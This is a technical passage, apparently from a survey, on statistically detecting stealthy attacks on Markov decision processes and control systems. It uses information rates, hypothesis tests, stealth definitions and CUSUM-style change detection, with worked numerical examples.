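A monitor of state frequencies could still detect Attack B indirectly. Longer stays make the share of time in Good vary more from one stretch of the record to the next. Over stretches of 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.018 in normal operation and 0.028 under Attack B, so an operator who compared many stretches could notice the wider spread. Counting transitions is a more direct way to detect the longer stays.

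Counting pairs of consecutive states can also miss an attack, because swapping two equally frequent actions leaves the frequency of every pair unchanged. An operator who records the commands should instead count triples of state, command and next state, since their frequencies determine the attacked kernel Q for every command that occurs.

### Attacks that lower the average reward

Although state frequencies are blind to some attacks, they do respond to every attack that lowers the average reward when the reward depends on the state alone. The long-run average reward is then

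Σ_s μ_Q(s) r(s)

and the attacker can change it only by changing μ_Q.

The same conclusion holds in Russo and Proutiere's main model, where the operator computes the reward from the state and the command. Averaging r(s, a) over the operator's policy, which the attacker does not influence, gives each state a fixed expected reward. An attack can therefore lower the average reward only by shifting the stationary distribution.

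The loss an attack causes sets a minimum on how far it shifts the stationary distribution. The drop in average reward is at most the total variation between the normal and attacked stationary distributions, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest reward. For Attack A, the drop equals this bound. The reward is 1 in Good and 0 in Worn, so the average reward and the share of time in Good both fall by 0.119. An attack that lowers the average reward by 0.01 could shift the distribution by as little as 0.01, which the operator would find much harder to notice.

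The result fails when the reward depends on the executed action, as the undetectable attacks of Santi and colleagues show.

The result also fails when the operator's losses depend on the system's history. For example, Attack B does harm if the third and later steps of a breakdown cost extra. The machine normally spends 4.2% of its time in these later steps, but 9.4% under Attack B. The operator can restore the result by including the length of the current breakdown in the state. Attack B then shifts the stationary distribution of the enlarged chain, and a monitor of that chain's state frequencies would detect the attack.

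### The first steps of an attack

The information rate describes the long run, but at first the system may not visit the states in their long-run proportions. This matters little for the machine. Under Attack A, the gap between the current probability of Good and its long-run value of 5/7 shrinks to 0.3 times its size at every step. After many steps, the expected evidence is 0.0317 nats per step plus a one-off amount, which is 0.018 nats if the attack begins in Good and −0.045 nats if it begins in Worn. The starting state therefore changes the total by about 0.063 nats, or two steps of evidence.

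Attackers have a practical reason to care about the early steps. Many methods for computing a policy maximise discounted reward, which multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Russo and Proutiere show that the attacker can treat detectability in the same way. Counting steps from the start of the attack, their discounted information rate is

I_γ(x) = (1 − γ) Σ_{t ≥ 0} γᵗ E[ D(x_t) | x₀ = x ]

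where D(x) is the KL divergence of the attacked from the normal next-state distribution in x. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread over more and more steps, and I_γ(x) converges to I from every starting state x. An attacker who wants to minimise the long-run average reward has no need for this approximation and can use I directly.

The convergence of I_γ, like the ergodic theorem, does not require aperiodicity. In the depot example with γ = 0.99, the discounted rate is 0.0969 nats if the attack starts at the depot and 0.0959 if it starts at one of the sites, both close to the long-run value of 0.0964.

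Russo and Proutiere also bound the error, and for this they do assume an aperiodic chain. They suppose that after t steps the total variation between the state distribution and μ_Q is at most Lθᵗ from every starting state, with L > 0 and θ between 0 and 1. If D* is the largest value of D(x), then

|I_γ(x) − I| ≤ (1 − γ) L D* / [ γ(1 − θ) − (1 − γ) L ]

whenever γ > 1 / (1 + (1 − θ)/L).

This threshold comes from the proof in the paper's appendix. The main text misprints it as 1 / (1 + (1 − θ)L), which is the same only if L = 1. The difference matters most for large L. With L = 5 and θ = 0.9, the misprinted threshold is 0.667 and the correct one is 0.980. At γ = 0.9, the misprinted threshold would allow the formula to be used, but the formula's right-hand side is then negative and cannot bound an absolute value.

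For Attack A, L = 5/7, θ = 0.3 and D* = 0.0444, so γ has to exceed 0.505. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.00046 nats, or about 1.5% of the information rate. The actual error is 0.00018 nats if the attack begins in Good and 0.00045 nats, nearly equal to the bound, if it begins in Worn.

A shorter argument gives a better bound. At step t, the expected divergence differs from I by at most D*Lθᵗ. Adding up these differences with their discount weights gives

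|I_γ(x) − I| ≤ (1 − γ) L D* / (1 − γθ)

This bound is never larger than the one in the paper, holds for every γ below 1, and is exact for Attack A when it begins in Worn. The paper's threshold on γ therefore comes from the method of proof and does not limit the approximation itself. But under either bound, a chain that converges slowly to its stationary distribution has θ close to 1, so the approximation needs a discount factor even closer to 1.

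In their inventory simulation, Russo and Proutiere found that the discounted and long-run values agreed closely for large discount factors. The discounted value never exceeded the long-run value in their tests, but it can do so in other cases. For Attack A starting in Good, the discounted value is 0.0319 at γ = 0.99, and the long-run value is 0.0317.

An attacker who uses the discounted rate may also fail to make the attack harder to detect in the long run. In the same simulation, Russo and Proutiere computed deterministic attacks with a penalty on discounted detectability. For penalty weights below about 12, changing the weight altered the damage but left the long-run information rate at about 0.56 nats per step, so an operator with a long record would have found all of these attacks equally easy to detect. They explain that the penalty reduced detectability only in the early steps.

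## Testing a record of fixed length

The information rate is the average evidence per step. An operator who must decide after a fixed number of steps also needs to know how often that decision will be wrong.

### The best possible test

If the operator knows both the normal and the attacked kernel, the best test raises the alarm when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same or smaller α has a smaller β. To achieve a given α exactly, the operator may have to decide at random when the ratio equals the threshold. A higher threshold lowers α and raises β.

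A threshold of zero minimises α + β. Let Pₙ and Qₙ be the probabilities of records of n steps in normal operation and under attack, and let R be the set of records that trigger the alarm. Then α = Pₙ(R) and β = 1 − Qₙ(R), so

α + β = 1 − [ Qₙ(R) − Pₙ(R) ]

The bracket is largest when R contains exactly the records that are more probable under attack, and it then equals the total variation between Qₙ and Pₙ. The smallest possible α + β is therefore one minus this total variation.

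This minimum is a natural measure of covertness. It equals 1 for an exactly undetectable attack and is close to 0 for one that the operator will almost certainly catch. Santi and colleagues use this scale in their theorem.

Suppose the machine is observed for 20 transitions, either in normal operation or under Attack A, and its starting state is drawn from the normal stationary distribution in both cases. Steps from Worn provide no evidence, so the log-likelihood ratio is 0.693w − 0.118g, where w is the number of wears and g is the number of steps on which the machine stays in Good. The best test raises the alarm if the machine wears at least three times, twice with g at most 11, or once with g at most 5. Adding the probabilities of these records gives α = 0.24 and β = 0.32, so the covertness of the attack after 20 steps is 0.57.

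### Bounds from the KL divergence

Exact sums like this are practical only for small systems, but KL divergence gives bounds that are easy to compute. Let K be the KL divergence of the attacked record from the normal one. Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality state that

total variation ≤ √(K/2)

total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−K))

For the 20 transitions, K = 0.642 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.567, so no test can get α + β below about 0.43. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a weaker lower bound of 0.31. Total variation is symmetric, so both inequalities also hold with the KL divergence in the other order, which is 0.611 nats here. Using that value raises Pinsker's lower bound to 0.45.

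*On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound up to a KL divergence of 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives the tighter one beyond that. From 2 nats onwards, Pinsker's inequality gives no information, because its upper bound on total variation is then at least 1, the largest possible value. The Bretagnolle–Huber lower bound on α + β is always positive, but it can be far below the true minimum, which makes detection look easier for the operator than it is. After 100 steps of Attack A, it guarantees only that α + β is at least 0.024, whereas a normal approximation to the log-likelihood ratio puts the true minimum near 0.2.

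*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves refined versions of both inequalities by reducing them to distributions over two outcomes. The same reduction gives a useful bound on any test. A test turns the record into a single answer, which is "attack" with probability 1 − β under attack and α in normal operation. Since processing data cannot increase KL divergence,

(1 − β) ln[ (1 − β)/α ] + β ln[ β/(1 − α) ] ≤ K

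An operator who allows α = 0.05 therefore has at most a 43% chance of detecting Attack A from 20 transitions.

### How fast the errors vanish

For long records, Santi and colleagues use large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of an unusual average falls as the data accumulate. Let ν be a pair distribution and T_ν the transition probabilities it implies. The probability that a chain with transition probabilities T produces pair frequencies close to ν falls roughly as e^(−nJ), where

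J(ν, T) = Σ_s ν(s) Σ_{s′} T_ν(s, s′) ln [ T_ν(s, s′) / T(s, s′) ]

and ν(s) is the share of pairs that begin with s. A chain with transition probabilities T_ν would produce such frequencies routinely, and each of the resulting records is about e^(−nJ) times as probable under T as under T_ν. The formula requires ν to have as many entries to each state as departures from it. No long record can violate this balance, because the numbers of entries and departures differ by at most one.

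If ν is the pair distribution of an attack and T describes normal operation, J is the information rate. The probability that 500 steps of normal operation produce pair frequencies close to those of Attack A is therefore roughly e^(−15.9), or about one in eight million.

A test makes an error when the pair frequencies fall on the wrong side of its boundary. In a long record, nearly all errors come from frequencies close to the most likely ones on that side. The rate at which α falls is therefore the smallest J(ν, T) among pair distributions ν that trigger the alarm, and the rate for β is the smallest J(ν, T_Q) among those that do not.

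Watanabe and Hayashi (2014), in *Finite-length Analysis on Tail probability for Markov Chain*, express the best trade-off through an eigenvalue. Let Λ(s) be the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entries are T to the power s times T_Q to the power 1 − s. If α falls at rate r, the fastest possible rate for β is the largest value of

[ −s r − Λ(s) ] / (1 − s)

over s from 0 up to but not including 1. They also give upper and lower bounds for records of finite length, which take no longer to compute for a long record than for a short one. Their results assume that both chains are irreducible and aperiodic and allow the same transitions.

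For Attack A the trade-off is as follows, with the threshold divided by the number of steps and all values in nats per step:

| Threshold on the log-likelihood ratio | Rate at which α falls | Rate at which β falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0306 | 0 | 0.0306 |
| 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| 0.0040 | 0.0100 | 0.0060 |
| 0.0317 | 0.0317 | 0 |

The lowest threshold is the long-run average of the log-likelihood ratio in normal operation, and the highest is its long-run average under attack. Between them, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed attack both fall exponentially as the record gets longer. If the operator sets the threshold so that both fall at the same rate, that rate is only about a quarter of what either can reach at an extreme threshold.

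*Information divergences of Markov chains and their applications* (2023) derives a comparable rate, called the Chernoff information, for a combined probability of error. The result assumes independently drawn pairs of states, so it does not apply directly to a single record in which each pair overlaps the next.

### Holding the false-alarm probability fixed

In practice, an operator often decides how many false alarms are tolerable and then makes β as small as possible. The Chernoff–Stein lemma describes this case. In the version that Santi and colleagues prove for Markov chains, the smallest β compatible with a fixed limit on α falls at the rate

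Σ_s μ(s) Σ_{s′} T(s, s′) ln [ T(s, s′) / T_Q(s, s′) ]

where μ is the normal stationary distribution. Call this rate D. It is the KL divergence per step with the normal chain first.

The proof uses the ergodic theorem, which implies that a long record from the normal system is almost certainly typical, meaning that it is about e^(nD) times as probable in normal operation as under attack. A test that accepts exactly the typical records as normal has a small α and a β of about e^(−nD). No other test can achieve a much smaller β. If a test accepts normal records with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is below 1/2, it must accept most of the typical records, and the ones it accepts have a total probability of around e^(−nD) under attack. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the lemma to continuous and correlated observations.

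For Attack A, D is 0.0306 nats per step. Setting e^(−0.0306n) to 0.01 gives about 150 steps, regardless of the operator's limit on α.

This is only a leading-order estimate, and it is too optimistic here. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2024), in *On the Second-Order Asymptotics of the Hoeffding Test and Other Divergence Tests*, give the next term for independent observations:

−ln β ≈ nD − z√(nV)

V is the variance of the log-likelihood ratio per observation in normal operation, and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Watanabe and Hayashi derive a counterpart for Markov chains, in which V also reflects the dependence between steps. For Attack A, V is about 0.057. With α = 0.05 and n = 150, the correction is 4.8 nats, slightly more than the leading term of 4.6. At this record length, the remaining terms, which grow like the logarithm of n, also matter.

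Approximating the log-likelihood ratio by a normal distribution under both hypotheses gives a better estimate. With α = 0.05, β is about 0.07 after 150 steps and falls to 0.01 after about 250.

### When the operator does not know the attack

The log-likelihood ratio requires a specific attacked kernel, which an operator rarely has. Hoeffding's test needs only the normal one. The operator counts the transitions in the record, forms the empirical pair distribution ν, and raises the alarm if J(ν, T) is at least some threshold η. (Santi and colleagues state this rule backwards in the text that introduces it, but correctly in their theorem.)

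They show that α then falls at rate η, and that β falls at a rate equal to the smallest value of J(ν, T_Q) over the pair distributions ν that the test accepts. If another test based on the record has an α that falls at rate η or faster, its β can't fall faster than this, whatever the attack. With η = 0.01, for example, β for Attack A falls at 0.0060 nats per step, the same rate as in the table above, where the operator knew the attack.

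The threshold must stay below the information rate of the attack. Attack A has an information rate of 0.0317, so with η = 0.04 the attacked machine's own pair distribution lies inside the region the test accepts. The probability of missing the attack, β, then approaches 1 as the record gets longer. No threshold above zero works for every attack, since an attacker can always choose a smaller change. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) extends the classical results for independent observations to sets of alternatives, and its example likewise keeps the alternatives a minimum distance from the normal distribution.

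The normal kernel may also be uncertain. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) treats the case where each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Adding all mixtures of a set's members to the set does not change the rate. An attacker therefore cannot reduce the operator's worst-case rate further than a list of attacks already allows by picking from that list at random.

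Not knowing the attack does weaken the test, although the exponential rates don't show it. For independent observations with k possible values, Harsha and colleagues show that Hoeffding's test has the same leading term as the Neyman–Pearson test but a larger correction, in which the square root of a chi-square quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom replaces z. At α = 0.05, z is 1.64, while the value for Hoeffding's test is 1.96 with two possible values and 5.49 with twenty. Hoeffding's test checks for departures in every direction, so it has to tolerate more random variation.

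They also replace the KL divergence in the test with other measures of difference. Many of these give the same correction, but some give a smaller one against certain alternatives. An operator who knows something about the likely attacks could choose a measure to suit them.

Earlier work on Markov chains set the threshold at η = −(ln α)/n, which treats the exponential rate as if it were the whole probability. Zhang and Paschalidis (2017), in *Statistical Anomaly Detection via Composite Hypothesis Testing for Markov Models*, derive the limiting distribution of the test statistic, a weighted sum of chi-square variables, and estimate the threshold by simulating from it. In their experiments, this threshold controlled false alarms better than the earlier one and kept detection satisfactory. They applied the test to simulated network traffic and to reports of traffic jams from the navigation app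 Waze.

If a chain has N states and every transition is possible, 2n times the statistic approaches a chi-square distribution with N(N − 1) degrees of freedom. When N = 2, this happens to give exactly the older threshold, so either method works for the machine. With four states and a target α of 0.05, the older threshold would produce false alarms about 92% of the time. A longer record does not lower this rate if α stays at 0.05.

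For Attack A with α = 0.05, the chi-square approximation gives about 340 steps for β to reach 0.01, compared with 250 when the operator knows the attack. For a ten-state chain with the same information rate, the approximation gives more than 1,000 steps, but at that length many transitions would be too rare for it to be reliable. Bounds that hold at every record length require other methods.

Zhang and Paschalidis assume that every transition has positive probability in normal operation, and suggest replacing any zero probabilities with a small positive number. After this replacement, a transition that should prove an attack counts as only a finite amount of evidence.

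### The two orders of KL divergence as measures of stealth

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence shows which error it limits. The first argument is the distribution the record appears to come from, and the second is the distribution of the system that produced it. A missed attack requires the attacked system to produce a record that looks normal, so KL(normal, attacked) limits how fast β can fall. A false alarm requires the normal system to produce a record that looks attacked, so KL(attacked, normal) limits how fast α can fall.

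Published definitions of stealth differ in the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps β below a fixed limit can make α fall faster than e^(−εn). This corresponds to a KL divergence of at most ε per step, with the distribution under attack as the first argument. Russo and Proutiere define ε-stealthiness as a limit on the information rate, with the arguments in the same order, but their definition concerns detection delay when the attack begins at an unknown time. Santi and colleagues use the opposite order in their version of the Chernoff–Stein lemma because they hold α fixed instead of β.

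Fang, Qi and colleagues, in *Stealthy Actuator Signal Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, argue that ε-stealthiness protects the attacker against detectors that limit β, whereas the detectors in common use hold α fixed. They call an attack (ε, δ)-stealthy if α cannot fall faster than rate ε when the detector limits β, and β cannot fall faster than rate δ when it limits α. Their theorem requires the KL divergence per step to be at most ε when the attack distribution is the first argument and at most δ when the normal distribution of the system is first.

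The paper illustrates the difference with two attacks on a monitored signal that is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.621 when there is no attack. One attack shifts the mean to 0.6 and the other raises the variance to 1.5483. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.29 nats per step, with the attack distribution as the first argument. (The paper gives 0.2816, which does not match its stated means and variances.) With α fixed at 0.05, the best test detects the shift in the mean sooner, because the reverse divergence is also 0.29 for that attack but only 0.16 for the larger variance.

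The link between ε-stealthiness and KL divergence also depends on ergodicity. Bai and colleagues require the observations to be ergodic for a small divergence to guarantee stealth, but Fang and colleagues omit this condition. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin once, at the start, and launches an attack with information rate I if it lands heads. The average divergence is about I/2 per step. But a detector that is allowed to miss 60% of attacks can ignore the cases where the coin lands tails and make α fall at rate I. The attack is therefore less stealthy than its average divergence suggests.

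For Attack A, the two orders of the divergence give 0.0317 and 0.0306, so the choice hardly matters. For other attacks, one order can give an infinite value and the other a tiny one. This happens with the earlier attack that causes an otherwise impossible breakdown with probability 0.001 per step, if it changes nothing else. The divergence with the attack first is infinite, so the attack is not ε-stealthy for any ε. With normal operation first, the divergence is only 0.001 nats per step, which reflects the long wait for the first breakdown.

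Now suppose the machine normally runs a harmless self-test with probability 0.001 per step, and the attack suppresses it. The attack-first divergence is 0.001 nats per step and the normal-first divergence is infinite. A single self-test proves that there is no attack, so an operator who raises the alarm exactly when the record contains no self-test never misses an attack. But the false-alarm probability α of this test takes about 3,000 steps to fall to 0.05. If α must be 0.05 after 1,000 steps, the best test detects the attack only 14% of the time.

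In both examples the smallest possible α + β after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, despite the infinite divergence. In general, α + β cannot fall faster than the smaller of the two rates, so if either rate is small, detection is slow for an operator who wants to avoid both errors. The two limits in (ε, δ)-stealthiness are meant to protect the attacker even from an operator who tolerates a fixed probability of one error in order to reduce the other.

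## Detecting an attack that starts at an unknown time

The tests so far label a finished record "normal" or "attack" and assume that one kernel produced all of it. In continuous monitoring, by contrast, the system runs normally at first, an attack may begin at any step, and the alarm should follow soon afterwards. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

### False alarms and delay

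The attack begins at step ν, which the operator does not know. After each step, the operator applies a stopping rule to the record so far to decide whether to raise the alarm. Let T be the step at which the operator raises it.

The error probabilities α and β are of little use here, because a detector that runs long enough will usually raise a false alarm and will also catch most attacks. The operator instead requires the mean time to false alarm, E_∞[T], to be at least T̄, where the subscript ∞ means that no attack ever begins. Among the rules that meet this requirement, the operator wants the one with the shortest detection delay after the attack begins at time ν.

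The delay depends on when the attack begins and on what the system happened to do beforehand. Lorden's criterion takes the worst case over both:

worst-case delay = sup_ν ess sup E_ν[ (T − ν)⁺ | record before ν ]

Here (T − ν)⁺ is the delay, or zero if the alarm comes before the attack, and "ess sup" is the largest value over all earlier records that have positive probability. Pollak's milder criterion averages over the earlier records that did not set off the alarm and takes the worst case only over ν. Russo and Proutiere use the worst case because the operator has no probability distribution for the attacker's starting time.

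### Lai's bound

Lai (1998), in *Information bounds and quick detection of parameter changes in stochastic systems*, established how short the delay can be. For an attack with information rate I, the smallest worst-case delay among rules with E_∞[T] ≥ T̄ satisfies

lim inf (worst-case delay) / ln T̄ ≥ 1/I as T̄ → ∞

so to leading order the delay is at least ln T̄ / I. The reason is that every step is a possible start of an attack. To keep false alarms to about one in T̄ steps, the operator has to wait until the record since some step is roughly T̄ times as probable under attack as in normal operation. That takes ln T̄ nats of evidence, which arrive at I nats per step.

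Russo and Proutiere remark that ergodic Markov chains satisfy Lai's assumptions, but do not check them individually. The bound needs the log-likelihood ratio after ν to be unlikely to grow faster than I nats per step, whatever was observed before ν. A detector that attains the bound needs the ratio to be unlikely to grow more slowly than that. An irreducible chain with finitely many states, even a periodic one, meets both conditions if the attack is absolutely continuous. The earlier observations matter only through the state in which the attack begins, and the average log-likelihood ratio per step converges to I from each of the finitely many states. With infinitely many states, the ergodic theorem alone is not enough, because an attack could begin so far from the usual states that convergence takes arbitrarily long.

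### The CUSUM detector

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", attains Lai's bound asymptotically when the operator knows both kernels. It keeps a running total W of the log-likelihood contributions z and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t), with W_0 = 0

The alarm sounds when W_t reaches a threshold c. Suppose the machine's record is Good, Good, Worn, Worn, Good, Good, Worn. An operator who runs one CUSUM for each attack gets these totals:

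| Step | Contribution for A | CUSUM for A | Contribution for B | CUSUM for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good to Good | −0.118 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Good to Worn | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Worn to Worn | 0 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Worn to Good | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Good to Good | −0.118 | 0.575 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Good to Worn | 0.693 | 1.269 | −0.693 | 0 |

The reset matters most after a long period of normal operation. Without it, 10,000 normal steps would bring the total for Attack A to about −306, and it would then take about 9,600 steps of the attack to bring the total back to zero. With the reset, detection is slowest when the attack begins with W at zero, because a positive total is closer to the alarm threshold.

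A threshold of c = ln T̄ is always high enough to keep the average time to a false alarm at T̄ or more. For each possible starting step, the record since that step has a likelihood ratio. In normal operation, the expected sum of these ratios grows by one per step when the two kernels allow the same transitions. A rule that stops when the sum reaches e^c therefore runs for at least e^c steps on average. CUSUM stops only when the largest single ratio reaches e^c, so it never stops earlier than that rule.

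Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, describe a general class of detectors with this property. They also note that the probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m e^(−c). Russo and Proutiere set the threshold c slightly higher by solving 2m e^(−c) = δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability allowed over m steps. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, c is 12.2.

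### Delays for Attacks A and B

For one false alarm per million steps, ln T̄ is 13.8. Dividing by the information rates gives the leading-order delays, in steps:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Information rate, in nats per step | 0.0317 | 0.0357 |
| One false alarm per million steps | 436 | 387 |
| One per ten million steps | 508 | 451 |
| One per million, with the information rate halved | 871 | 773 |

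Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10 / I steps to the detection delay, where I is the information rate. That is 73 steps for Attack A and 64 for Attack B. Halving the information rate doubles the delay. The delay therefore depends much more on the information rate, which an attacker can lower, than on how rare the operator requires false alarms to be.

These are asymptotic estimates, and at this false-alarm rate they are too pessimistic. Attack A allows a closer calculation, because steps from Worn carry no evidence and steps from Good are independent draws. Renewal theory shows that a CUSUM with c = 13.8 has a mean time to false alarm of about 44 million steps, not one million. Lowering the threshold to 10.0 brings the mean time to false alarm down to a million steps and the worst-case delay to about 295. This delay differs from the leading-order figure by about 140 steps,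 and the difference stays nearly constant as T̄ grows, so it becomes relatively less important. Lai's formula gives the correct slope, but for a finite T̄ it is not a strict lower bound.

### When the starting time has a known distribution

If a fault rather than an adversary causes the change, the operator may have a reasonable idea of how often changes occur. Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, assume that the change occurs with probability ρ at each step until it happens. The operator updates the probability p that it has already happened. With p̄ = p + ρ(1 − p) and L the likelihood ratio of the latest step, Bayes' rule gives

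new p = p̄L / (p̄L + 1 − p̄)

For Attack A with ρ = 0.001, a wear has L = 2 and raises p from 0.10 to 0.18.

For independent observations, the best rule raises the alarm when p exceeds a fixed threshold. Dahlin and colleagues prove that for a Markov chain the threshold depends on the current state. For the machine, one would expect a lower threshold in Worn than in Good. The next step can provide evidence about Attack A only when the machine is in Good, so there is more reason to wait there.

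In one simulation, the change permutes the effects of the actions in a randomly generated MDP, which is equivalent to an attacker swapping actions. When the controller detects the change, it switches to a policy suited to the new kernel. Its total cost was within 0.7% of the cost for a controller told when the change occurred. In an inventory problem, the difference reached about 3.4%. These results measure the cost of control, not the detection delay, and they depend on the assumed distribution of starting times, which an attacker can make misleading by choosing when to start.

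### When the operator does not know the attack

A CUSUM designed for one attack can fail completely against another. The total of the CUSUM designed for Attack A drifts downwards by 0.064 nats per step before resets under Attack B, because the machine wears less often than usual. The total of the one designed for Attack B drifts downwards by 0.109 nats per step under Attack A. Each detector is less likely to raise an alarm during the other attack than in normal operation.

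An operator who suspects only a few attacks can run one CUSUM for each and act on the first alarm. By the argument above, raising every threshold by ln K, where K is the number of detectors, preserves the guarantee on false alarms. With two detectors, this adds about 20 steps to the delay.

When any attack is possible, the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) rule replaces the known attacked kernel with the one that best fits the record:

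g_t = max over starting steps k of [ max over attacked kernels Q of Σ_{i=k}^{t} ln ( Q(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i) / P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i) ) ]

If the operator records only states and allows every possible kernel, the inner maximum over n steps is n times the statistic J in Hoeffding's test. The GLR rule then applies that test to the most recent n steps of the record, for every possible n, and acts on the largest value of nJ.

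Testing every possible starting step takes a lot of computation, because the number of steps to test grows with the record and each needs its own estimate of the kernel. Russo and Proutiere therefore searched only 38 windows in their inventory simulation, ranging from the last 5 steps to the last 190 in increments of 5.

A test with a limited window cannot accumulate enough evidence against a weak attack. In 190 steps, the longest window, Attack A yields about 6 nats on average, less than half of the 13.8 needed to limit false alarms to about one per million steps. An attack would have to yield about 0.073 nats per step to reach that threshold within the window, and an attacker who knows the window length can stay below this rate.

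Fitting the kernel also makes ordinary randomness look like evidence of an attack. If a window contains a single step, from Good to Worn, the best-fitting kernel gives that step a probability of 1, so it contributes ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, compared with 0.69 for an operator who knows Attack A. Over a long window of normal operation, the fitted log-likelihood ratio averages about N(N − 1)/2 nats for a chain with N states in which every transition is possible. This average is 1 nat for the machine but 45 for a chain with ten states, where a threshold of 13.8 would produce constant false alarms. Fitting also raises the statistic under attack, which offsets at least part of the 45 nats. But the threshold must also allow for random variation around the average in every window, and this lengthens the delay.

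### Estimating the normal kernel as well

CUSUM and the GLR rule both require the normal kernel. In *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions*, Gulaguli, Singh and Bansal (2025) estimate this kernel by counting transitions in an early part of the record that they assume is normal. To avoid specifying the attack, they use a universal code, a compression method such as Lempel–Ziv that approaches the best possible compression whichever chain produced the data. If the code compresses recent data much better than the estimated normal kernel predicts, another kernel probably produced that data.

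Their detector subtracts an allowance λ at every step so that the total drifts downwards in normal operation. (The printed formula multiplies λ by the number of steps since monitoring began. It should use the number since the candidate starting step, or the penalty would delay detection of a late attack by an ever larger amount.) When the estimate of the normal kernel is accurate, the leading-order delay becomes

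ln T̄ / (I − λ)

Setting λ to half the information rate of Attack A doubles the delay from 436 to 871 steps. The detector is not designed to catch attacks with an information rate below λ. λ must exceed the error in the estimated normal kernel, so a longer training period permits a smaller λ.

Gulaguli and colleagues prove their results for finite chains, under a condition that makes large shortfalls in the average log-likelihood ratio rare enough. They also assume that observations after the change are independent of those before it. A machine under attack violates this assumption because it continues from the state it was in when the attack began. Lai's conditions allow such dependence.

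Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, detect changes without estimating the transition kernel. They cut the record into blocks of m steps and compare the pairs of consecutive states in each block with those in a reference block from normal operation. They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two samples' averages of any function in a chosen class. They then subtract a constant σ from each discrepancy and add up the results as in CUSUM.

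The same method works for a hidden Markov model, in which the operator sees only a random signal that depends on the state. The method then compares pairs of consecutive signals, so it can detect an attack only if the attack changes the distribution of those pairs. If the pairs' distribution stays the same, longer sequences may reveal the attack.

The method requires a continuing supply of normal reference data, and both chains must be uniformly ergodic, meaning they converge to their stationary distributions at a geometric rate that holds for every starting state. Uniform ergodicity excludes periodic chains such as the robot's. Zhang and colleagues show that the mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows linearly. The delay therefore grows as ln T̄, the same order as Lai's bound, but the constant need not be 1/I.

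The proof of the false-alarm result contains an error. It bounds the expectation of e^(qS), where S is the contribution of one block, by an expression that tends to 0 as q falls to 0. This bound fails for small q because the expectation tends to 1. The result can be repaired if σ exceeds 2a, where a is the paper's bound on the average discrepancy between a normal block and the normal pair distribution. Hoeffding's lemma then gives a mean time to false alarm of at least m e^(4(σ − 2a)c).

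This condition requires long blocks. For Attack A, with a class of functions that treats all distinct pairs as equally different, the false-alarm and delay guarantees together require m to be about 2,700 steps. An operator who knew both kernels would usually have detected the attack long before the first block ended. The simulations used blocks of 5 to 15 steps and values of σ far below 2a, so the guarantees do not apply to them.

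The measured delays are nevertheless short. In a simulated direct-current microgrid, Zhang and colleagues changed the distribution of an electrical disturbance and obtained these results with blocks of 5 steps:

| Change in the disturbance | Mean time to false alarm, in steps | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean from 0 to 5 | 13,839 | 5.8 |
| Variance from 1 to 4 | 5,404 | 50.5 |
| Both | 4,276 | 5.1 |

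The change in variance takes longer to detect without a model. An operator who knew the circuit could recover the disturbance from consecutive states and would gain about 0.81 nats per step, which would reduce the leading-order delay from 50 steps to 11 at the same false-alarm rate.

A detector based on an incorrect model can perform worse than a data-driven detector that uses no model. For a short circuit in a simulated solar power system, the data-driven detector had an average delay of 20.6 steps and a mean time to false alarm of 4,486 steps. A detector based on a circuit model with one incorrect parameter had almost the same delay, 20.0 steps, but its mean time to false alarm was only 225 steps.

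All these methods fail if the attack is already under way when the operator collects the reference data, because the operator then learns the attacked kernel as normal. Saha and Ramdas's method needs no reference data. For each distribution that could be the normal one, it adds up the evidence against that distribution over all possible starting steps, and it raises the alarm only when the smallest of these totals is large. An alarm means that no single distribution explains the whole record well. Saha and Ramdas develop the method mainly for independent observations and extend it to Markov chains with two states, such as the machine. Their bound on the mean time to false alarm holds for every threshold, not just asymptotically.

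However, their detector cannot detect an attack that begins at the first step, because a normal system with the same kernel would produce an identical record. The worst case over starting times therefore includes an undetectable attack, so Lai's bound does not apply. Saha and Ramdas instead study changes that occur after a long normal period. Under suitable conditions, the leading-order delay is again ln T̄ / I, the same as if the operator had known both distributions.

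An operator may also want the probability of ever raising a false alarm to stay below α. If the attacked distribution could itself be the normal one, then on data drawn entirely from it, the detector must have a probability of at least 1 − α of never raising an alarm. When both distributions allow the same observations, a finite normal period before the attack cannot reduce this probability to zero. The average delay is therefore infinite, because the detector may never detect the attack, and guarantees on the delay can hold only with high probability.

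## How much harm can go with a given information rate

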